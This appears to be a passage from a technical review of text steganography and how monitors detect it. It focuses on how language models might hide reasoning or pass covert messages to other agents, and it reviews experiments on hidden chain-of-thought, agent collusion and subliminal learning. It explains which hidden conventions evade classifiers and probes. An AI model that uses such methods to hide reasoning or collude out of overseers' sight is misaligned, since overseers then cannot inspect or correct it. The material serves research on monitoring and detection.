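The definition works like a game. The monitor, A, is any program whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the key length λ. It chooses messages and receives texts in return. Either all of these are stegotexts made with a secret key k, or all are ordinary samples from the model that ignore the messages. The scheme is secure if

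|Pr[A answers "stego" when given stegotexts] − Pr[A answers "stego" when given ordinary samples]| < negl(λ),

where negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial as the key gets longer. The monitor is allowed to choose the messages because a scheme should remain hidden even from someone who knows or guesses what the sender wants to say.

A scheme can be secure under one of the two definitions but not the other. Suppose sender and receiver share a 256-bit key and use it to generate all their random numbers. For any message the monitor chooses, the scheme can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ texts, one per key. The weather model's ordinary output of 1,000 words is spread over about 2¹⁷⁴³ roughly equally likely texts, so an ordinary text is almost certainly not one of the possible stegotexts. A monitor with unlimited time could try every key and distinguish stegotexts from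 ordinary texts, and Cachin's divergence for that message would be enormous. No real computer can try 2²⁵⁶ keys, so the scheme can still be secure under the computational definition.

A trained classifier is a program with limited running time, so the computational guarantee covers it. To defeat a scheme that meets the definition, the classifier would have to find a regularity in the pseudo-random numbers that cryptographers have missed. Adding training examples or enlarging the network is unlikely to achieve that.

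### Which schemes claim zero divergence

Yan and colleagues compare six schemes whose designers call them provably secure. Four (iMEC, Discop, SparSamp and range coding) keep the model's distribution unchanged at each generation step, but ADG and Meteor do not. The label "provably secure" therefore doesn't guarantee that a scheme's stegotexts are statistically indistinguishable from the model's ordinary output.

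The qualification "at each generation step" matters because it treats the random numbers as truly random. With a key of ordinary length, protection over a long exchange depends on the computational guarantee, which has several conditions.

**The model's output must be what people expect on the channel.** A scheme that matches GPT-2 perfectly still produces GPT-2 text, which stands out among human messages. In *Zero-shot Generative Linguistic Steganography*, Lin, Luo and colleagues (2024) split the gap between real text and stegotext into the same two parts as Yan and Murawaki, but measure it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a symmetric variant of KL divergence. They then drop the part between real text and the model. They call this a "strong assumption" but consider it justified by how well language models perform. Their own measurements cast doubt on it. They found a JSD of 0.18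 between ADG's stegotexts and film reviews, and 0.26 for tweets, even though ADG hardly changes its model's distribution and the model had been trained on the covers themselves. Most of that gap probably comes from the language model. Lin and colleagues warn against using JSD to rank different schemes, so these figures are better evidence that a gap exists than of its exact size.

**The hidden bits must look random.** *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* points out that perfect security needs no secret key if the hidden data is already indistinguishable from noise. Most messages are not, so without encryption, a monitor with the model and the prompt could run the receiver's procedure on every text and check for a readable message. The monitor would need to know the scheme but would not need a classifier.

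**Each message needs fresh random numbers.** Suppose a sender uses Discop with two copies of the weather distribution, shifted by half the line, and the shared random number for the next word is 0.2. One copy gives "fine" and the other gives "cold". If the sender restarts the same random sequence for every message with this opening, the next word will always be "fine" or "cold", while the model would write "wet" or "grim" a quarter of the time. In ordinary text, the chance that 20 such messages would all avoid "wet" and "grim" is only 0.3%. The image networks of 2015 that seemed unaffected by new cameras probably benefited from this kind of mistake.

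**The program must sample exactly.** A small divergence can return through rounding, a bug, an unusual way of ending texts, or a shortened vocabulary that innocent senders don't share. If a monitor has the right model, the likelihood test is well suited to finding such faults because it needs no examples of the faulty program's output.

**The receiver must be able to recover the tokens by a method that doesn't distort the text.** A language model can produce the same written word, "unhappy", as one token or as "un" followed by "happy". If the receiver's program splits the word differently, it may decode the rest of the message incorrectly. Sender and receiver can prevent this by avoiding ambiguous tokens, but that changes how often those tokens appear.

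Of the six remedies that Yan and colleagues compare, three guarantee correct recovery of the message but change the distribution, and two preserve the distribution but sometimes fail to recover the message. Only SyncPool guarantees recovery and preserves the distribution, but the computation it needs grows faster than the number of candidate tokens. They list finding a method with both properties that needs little computation as an open problem. Each of the three remedies that change the distribution adds a trace to every text, even if the scheme itself adds none.

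## Encodings invented by language models

People designed all the embedding schemes described so far, usually as a separate program that chooses a language model's words. A language model might also devise its own way of hiding information, either to pass messages to another model or to conceal its reasoning from a monitor. No training set contains such an encoding, and perhaps nobody knows its rule.

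### Four degrees of novelty

| What is new | Example | Can the monitor make labelled examples? |
|---|---|---|
| The settings | RNN-Stega at 3 bits per word instead of 1 | Yes, by running the known program with other settings |
| A published scheme absent from training | ADG, for a detector trained on Huffman coding | Yes, by running the published program |
| An unpublished family of schemes | A private program with a rule nobody has described | Only after getting hold of the program or its rule |
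| A convention between models, carried by meaning | Agents who signal through their choice of which true fact to mention | Only if the monitor can tell when the models are using it |

The rows are ordered by how little information the monitor has, which doesn't exactly match how badly a detector will do. New settings can defeat a detector, as when a higher payload reverses the trace that RNN-Stega leaves, but a completely new program may leave much the same trace as a known one.

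As an example of the last row, suppose one agent sends weather reports to another and knows a private fact, either A or B. On a calm, clear day, it can truthfully mention the light wind or the clear sky. If it mentions the wind for A and the sky for B, the receiver can learn the fact from a report that is fluent, true and relevant.

If A and B are equally common, each remark appears in half the reports, and an agent that isn't hiding a message might well produce the same mix. If it does, the divergence between the two kinds of text is zero, so by Cachin's bound no detector that sees only the reports can do better than guessing.

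### Why such a convention may be the hardest to detect

The argument that a convention between models is harder to detect than any other unseen scheme has five premises:

1. No labelled examples of the convention exist.
2. Text known to be free of messages is hard to obtain from the same model.
3. The signal may lie in which true and relevant things the model mentions.
4. The convention may change once a monitor penalizes it.
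5. The messages may be so short that they leave little evidence.

A monitor can easily generate labelled examples of a published scheme that was absent from training, but not of a private program or a convention that a model invented. In this respect, models are no different from human senders who keep their schemes secret. Developers could train models to invent encodings and use the results as examples, but a detector trained on those would face scheme mismatch again when applied to a different convention.

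A lack of clean text is a problem mainly when the model itself invents the encoding. If a separate program hides the messages, a monitor with the same model can switch the program off and generate as much clean text as it needs. If the model has learned to hide messages, its ordinary output may already contain them. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) calls this circular, because collecting innocent text requires knowing which texts are innocent. When agents write to each other, a detector can't rely on signs of machine writing either, since every message has them.

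This problem also defeats the likelihood test. Suppose a model has learned to write "fine" with probability 0.9 when the private fact is A and 0.1 when it is B. If the monitor runs the model with the full prompt, which contains A, the predicted and observed rates of "fine" will both be 90%. The encoding is part of the model's own probabilities, so the test finds nothing unusual.

A monitor could instead take its cover texts from an earlier version of the model, or from tasks that give the model no information to conceal. Both options are reasonable, but they introduce cover-source mismatch. Anwar and colleagues note that normal reasoning text varies widely between models and training methods. Odd wording may be a harmless result of training, and a text with a hidden message may look normal.

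People can also send signals through meaning. Simmons's prisoners could agree beforehand that a remark about the weather means "tonight". Anwar and colleagues also describe coverless steganography, in which a sender selects an existing item whose natural features already match the message, leaving no alteration to find. A signal in the meaning may be easier to read than one in word frequencies. If it relies on common associations, such as gloomy wording for bad news, another language model can probably understand it without being told the code.

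Training can change a model's encoding scheme automatically if it rewards outputs that a detector doesn't flag, whereas human senders have to notice the monitor before they change theirs. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) found that models trained against probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activations) evaded them. They also found that purpose-built test prompts made detection possible again.

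A convention can also drift when there is no detector to avoid. Anwar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a model first conveyed information through the tone of its text, which any model could read, and switched to a private encoding after much more training. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping some detectors out of training and using them only for tests. If two separate models share the convention, both have to change in compatible ways, which is harder than changing a convention used by one model to read its own notes.

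Short hidden messages are hard to detect under any scheme. At the payloads Lei and colleagues used, a 25-word review would contain roughly 60 to 135 hidden bits, but an agent needs only one bit to tell another "yes" or "no". A monitor can still combine evidence from many messages if they use the same convention.

Only one of the five premises, the lack of clean text, is specific to encodings that a model invents. The other four also apply to a careful human sender with a private scheme, although training could make a model change its encoding faster than a person would. The argument is strongest when all five hold, because a classifier then has no reliable examples of either class and little evidence in each message.

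### What models have managed so far

The argument also depends on models being able to hide information well. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested this for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Developers read this text, or have another model read it, to check for bad behaviour. The check would be much less useful if a model could hide its real reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

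Karpov asked models to answer an everyday question while solving a second problem and hiding the working in the answer, using an encoding supplied in the prompt. The main test covered three Claude models (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini). The hidden problems were multi-step arithmetic, long additions, linear equations and mazes. Two models had no maze test because Karpov found no suitable difficulty for them, which left 18 combinations of model and problem type, with 50 attempts each.

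He adjusted the difficulty for each model and kept only problems that it solved with visible reasoning but not when it had to answer at once. An attempt counted as a success only if all of these held:

- The hidden answer was correct.
- A monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not detect the hidden content.
- The model failed the same problem when it answered directly.
- The model also failed it after writing 400 full stops, which give it more computation but no place to reason in words.

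The success rate was zero in most combinations and at most 11% in the rest. The monitor usually caught models that solved the hidden problem, and models that evaded it had usually not solved the problem. Some models ignored the instruction to hide anything, some refused, and some wrote text that looked encoded but decoded to nonsense.

Karpov also compared hidden reasoning directly with the full stops. Across all five models, there were 25 problems that only hidden reasoning solved without detection, and 211 that only the full stops solved. The gap varied widely between models. The counts were 0 and 128 for Opus 4.6, and 11 and 14 for GPT-5.4-mini.

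The low success rate for Opus 4.6 is less informative than it seems, because the model solved at least 128 of its 150 problems after writing full stops. That left at most 22 that could have counted as successes under the last condition. It still failed on all of those, but the sample is small. The result also shows that the model could solve most of the problems without writing any useful words, hidden or otherwise.

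A second experiment tested hiding alone. The prompt specified a sequence of numbers, and the model had to encode it in an answer to an unrelated question. Karpov tried this with 34 models from six families, in more than 10,000 trials. Claude Opus 4.5 did best at four digits:

| Digits to hide | Numbers encoded correctly | Whole sequences correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92% | 54% |
| 8 | 79% | 54% |
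| 16 | 29% | 0% |
| 26 | 19% | 0% |

Opus 4.5 encoded all of its eight-digit sequences correctly when every number had a single digit. Average accuracy rose from 43% to 55% over three versions of Opus. Karpov reports how often a monitor with no hint about the encoding missed encoded texts from three models. It missed at least 88% of them, and about 99% of the single-digit ones from Opus 4.5.

These models could therefore hide a short sequence but could not reason and hide the reasoning at the same time. The experiments are only indirect evidence about encodings that models invent, because Karpov gave the models their schemes. He also relied on prompts alone, turned off internal reasoning where he could, and used a single monitor. He notes that fine-tuning might produce abilities that prompts don't reveal, and newer models have appeared since.

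Passing a message to another agent is easier than hiding a whole chain of reasoning, and the evidence on it is less reassuring. Rippin, Marshall and colleagues found that agents can build working covert channels but have difficulty agreeing on exact settings without prior contact (*Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, 2026). Dineen, Ren and colleagues found that some pairs of agents developed a private convention through repeated interaction, without being given a code (*Despite Instructions*, 2026).

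### A monitor that can rerun the model

Unlike the warden in Simmons's prisoners' problem, who sees only the letters, the operator of a group of agents also has the models and usually their prompts and histories. This access makes up for much of what a classifier lacks.

The simplest check uses existing records. In the weather example, the operator can't detect the encoding from the reports alone, but can compare them with the private facts the sender knew at the time. If the remarks were unrelated to the facts, the two would match perfectly over 20 reports, in either direction, only about once in 500,000 trials.

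The operator can also run the sender again with the private fact changed and everything else the same. If the model mentions the wind with probability 0.9 given A and 0.1 given B, its reports reveal something about the fact. For any text, the amount is

log₂ ( p(text | prompt with A) / p(text | prompt with B) ).

A report that mentions the wind scores about 3.2 bits in favour of A. A score near zero means that even a receiver who knows the convention could learn almost nothing from this text about which fact was true. The test needs no stegotexts and no clean reference model.

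A shared key doesn't protect the sender from an operator who can replay the agents' weights, prompts, histories and tools. Any key the agents share must be somewhere in these, so the operator can hold it fixed while changing the hidden fact. If the receiver can recover the fact with the key, the sender's text must still depend on the fact. This doesn't violate Cachin's bound, which limits a monitor who sees only the text.

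The operator has to guess which fact to change. Changing it may also alter the report for legitimate reasons, as changing a storm warning should, so the test works best for facts that should not affect the message. If the two agents belong to different companies, neither company can rerun both. A model might also behave differently if it detects that the rerun is a test.

Anthropic has used paraphrasing to look for encoded reasoning learned in training, according to Anwar and colleagues. Its researchers had a language model paraphrase another model's reasoning, then trained some copies of the base model on the original texts and others on the paraphrases. If the copies trained on the originals did better, the original wording may have carried information that the paraphrases lost. But a paraphrase can also lose legitimate reasoning steps, which would produce a false alarm. Some encodings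 also survive paraphrasing, probably including those that depend on which facts the text mentions.

### Measuring hidden content by its usefulness

Anwar and colleagues propose measuring hidden content by what it allows a reader to do. A hidden message normally has a purpose, so an agent that can decode it should make better decisions than an equally able agent that can't. They call the agent that may know the code the Receiver and the trusted agent that does not know it the Sentinel.

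The monitor, whom they call the Auditor, chooses an auditing task with known correct answers and a score, such as accuracy. Both agents attempt the task with and without the suspect text Z. For each of them, the usable information in Z is the improvement in the best score it can achieve:

I(agent) = best score with Z − best score without Z.

The steganographic gap is the difference between the two agents:

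Δ = I(Receiver) − I(Sentinel).

Dividing the gap by I(Receiver) gives the normalized gap, which is the share of the text's usefulness that only the Receiver can access. Suppose both agents answer 50% of questions correctly without the text, and with it the Receiver reaches 90% and the Sentinel 60%. The text raises the Receiver's accuracy by 40 points and the Sentinel's by 10, so the gap is 30 points and the normalized gap is 30/40, or 0.75.

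The gap depends on how useful the hidden message is for the task, not on how many bits it contains. A single bit can produce a large gap if it settles an important decision, and a long message produces none if it is of no use for the task. The gap can also reveal messages from a distribution-preserving scheme, because it is measured by comparing what readers do with the text rather than from the text's statistics.

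### Tests of the steganographic gap

Current models have only limited ability to hide reasoning, so Anwar and colleagues mostly simulated hidden reasoning. They began with reasoning texts from Qwen2.5-14B on mathematics questions, general-knowledge questions and a coin-flip tracking task. The Receiver saw the plain text, while the Sentinel saw a version with some words in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. As the share of ciphered words rose from none to all, the normalized gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. The researchers had created the difference between the two agents themselves, so this result is a check that the measure works as expected.

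Their next experiment came closer to a private convention. They trained one model to use four codewords for heads and tails while tracking coin flips, another to use two of the same four, and a third to use none.

| Receiver | Sentinel | Normalized gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four codewords | None | 0.92 |
| Four codewords | Two codewords | 0.29 |
| Two codewords | None | 0.70 |

The Sentinels in the last two rows each lacked two of the Receiver's codewords, but their gaps differ greatly. The Sentinel that had learned two codewords may have inferred the others more easily from context. The gap therefore reflects what a particular Sentinel can infer as well as how much of the code it was taught.

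A third experiment used GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of ciphered reasoning about computer programs. The auditing task was to recover a secret input from the reasoning. The gap grew with the number of training examples. Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than those based on the newer GPT-5, perhaps because models of the same family can partly decode each other's encodings. A model from the suspect model's family may therefore be a better monitor than a more capable model from another family.

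Sentinels also worked out the meaning of the codewords in the coin task more often when they had to reason for longer, and the gap shrank. Anwar and colleagues then trained a small model to rewrite the coded texts so that the Sentinel could use them, without making them less useful to the Receiver. This nearly eliminated the gap. The measure can therefore help a monitor decode a convention as well as discover it.

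In one experiment, researchers trained a model to convey nationality through tone instead of a cipher. They trained it to summarize loan applications negatively for English applicants and positively for Welsh ones, and penalized it for naming the nationality. The data were biased so that nationality determined the correct loan decision. Both the trained model and an untrained Sentinel predicted the decision from the summaries with 88% accuracy. The steganographic gap was not positive because the tone was as clear to the Sentinel as to the Receiver.

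Karpov calls such signals dog-whistling and does not count them as steganography, but the distinction hardly matters to a monitor who wants to stop unfair loan decisions. A gap of zero shows that the trained model has no private advantage, but the summaries could still be harmful.

### What replaces the cover distribution

Measuring the steganographic gap doesn't require examples of clean text, but the monitor must have a trusted Sentinel that is about as capable as the Receiver and doesn't know the code. If the Sentinel is less capable, a gap may appear without a hidden message. If it benefits more from ordinary explanations than the Receiver does, the gap can be negative, as happened with a smaller Qwen model. Anwar and colleagues suggest using several Sentinels, since a gap that persists with very capable ones is better evidence of a hidden message.

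The monitor also has to choose the right auditing task. In one test, ROT13 left numbers readable, so the Sentinel could still use the ciphered texts to solve mathematics problems, and the gap was near zero. The gap on the same texts was large when the task was to tell whether the model had written that it was being evaluated. A monitor who used only the mathematics task would have missed this gap. In the weather example, the monitor would have to ask about the private fact, which requires some idea of what the agents might tell each other.

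Finally, the monitor must be able to replay the text safely and see its effect within the test. The test would miss an agent that stores a hidden instruction and acts on it a month later. It would also miss a Receiver that deliberately did badly on the auditing task, although Anwar and colleagues argue that the Receiver would have to match the Sentinel's performance without knowing who the Sentinel is.

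The gap is also an average over many texts and tasks, so it suits auditing a model better than screening individual messages. A trained classifier takes much less compute to run on every message. Anwar and colleagues suggest screening with statistical detectors first and using their own method for closer investigation, but the screening would miss any convention that leaves no statistical trace. A monitor could also audit a random sample of the agents to catch such conventions.

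### A hidden signal that nobody designed

Text from one language model can affect another in ways that neither developers nor readers would expect. Cloud, Le and colleagues describe one such effect, which they call subliminal learning, in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, April 2026). *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers prompt a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on those numbers. The student sometimes acquires the teacher's fondness for cats, although the training data never mention them.

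Harmful behaviour also passed from teacher to student. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, students trained on number sequences from a misaligned teacher produced harmful outputs, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations. Nature Asia also reports that the mechanism is still unclear and that the traits in the study, such as favourite animals and trees, were simple.

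This result fits the first premise about model conventions, because nobody had a labelled example of the signal beforehand. But the student acquired the trait by training on many examples, not by reading a message the teacher had chosen, so the result is not evidence that one agent can send another a secret in a single reply.

The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model, such as when both were GPT-4.1. A monitor that tests suspect data on an unrelated model might therefore find nothing. Fine-tuning a copy of the intended student could reveal the trait, but the monitor would still have to test for the right one. A classifier trained on labelled number sequences with and without a particular trait might also learn to recognize them, but it could easily fail on another trait.

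Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Cloud and colleagues also found it in a small open Qwen model, and other researchers found it in a small open Gemma model. However, the paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small number of added parameters.

### Detectors that read activations

A monitor that has access to the model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers the model computes internally while reading and writing. These may reveal a secret hidden in the text if the model has to represent the secret before it can hide it.

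Reasoning encoded with a simple cipher can be decoded without labelled examples. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model to reason in ROT13. They then used the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into word predictions by applying its output layer to them. The intermediate-to-late layers contained much of the reasoning in plain English, and an automatic procedure reconstructed whole passages with substantial accuracy. The result may not carry over to a private convention in ordinary prose, because ROT13 is a known cipher and its text is visibly encoded.

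In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) studied models fine-tuned to leak secrets from their prompts in fluent text. They examined the models' activations because ordinary fine-tuning also changes word frequencies, so a change in the output is poor evidence of leaking. They tested two kinds of probe on 1,000 samples with different secrets, using prompts unlike those in the fine-tuning data.

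When the monitor knew the encoding, probes predicted the individual hidden bits with 95% to 100% accuracy in the last layer of most of the leaking models, compared with about 60% in the original models. When it did not, Westphal and colleagues tried to recover a numerical representation of the secret itself with a different probe. They report that this worked for all the encodings they tested, although one fully fine-tuned model differed less clearly from the original.

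The hidden bits were also scrambled so that nobody could recover the secret from the text. Without knowledge of the code, the secret's representation could still be recovered from activations in most cases, but the bits could be predicted in only three of eight.

Westphal and colleagues fitted new probes to each model, using secrets they had placed in the prompts. This is a good way to audit a suspect model, but it doesn't test whether one trained detector works on other encodings. It also requires the monitor to know what kind of information might leak. Because the comparison was with the original models, the results don't show how often the probes would flag a model fine-tuned for innocent purposes.

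Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*. They trained probes on the activations of agents in committee discussions, where some agents had instructions to collude, and combined the scores of all the agents in a group. They then applied the probes, without further training, to blackjack games in which colluding agents passed on information about the cards through public signals, an encoding unlike anything in the training data.

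On each of four open models, the best way of combining the scores reached an AUROC (the chance that a random colluding group outscores a random innocent one) of 0.99 to 1.00. Language models that read only the transcripts could not tell colluding games from innocent ones without examples of this type of signalling. Given examples from the probes' training data, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 colluding runs.

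An AUROC of 0.99 is impressive transfer, but it may not be enough when messages are rare. If the scores of colluding and non-colluding groups follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with this AUROC would catch about 83% of colluding groups at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only about a third at the rate of one in 11,000 from the earlier monitoring example. Rose and colleagues also found that the best way to combine scores varied by task, so someone running a monitor would not know in advance which to use. They cite later work in which probes still ranked agents well when the agents knew about the monitoring, but sometimes caught far fewer at a fixed threshold.

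The probes may also have learned to recognize an agent's instructions rather than a hidden message. In the benchmark, colluding and innocent agents receive different instructions, which their activations reflect. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) therefore adds agents that receive the same instructions as the colluding agents but refuse to collude. A probe that also flags these agents is detecting the prompt rather than the decision to collude, much as a text classifier can detect machine writing instead of a hidden message.

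Agents that develop a convention on their own have no such instruction for a probe to detect. Rose and colleagues tested their probes in environments built by other researchers, where agents colluded without being asked to, and the probes transferred only partially. In one of these environments, the agents openly mentioned their coordination in 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so a monitor could not have relied on the transcripts either.
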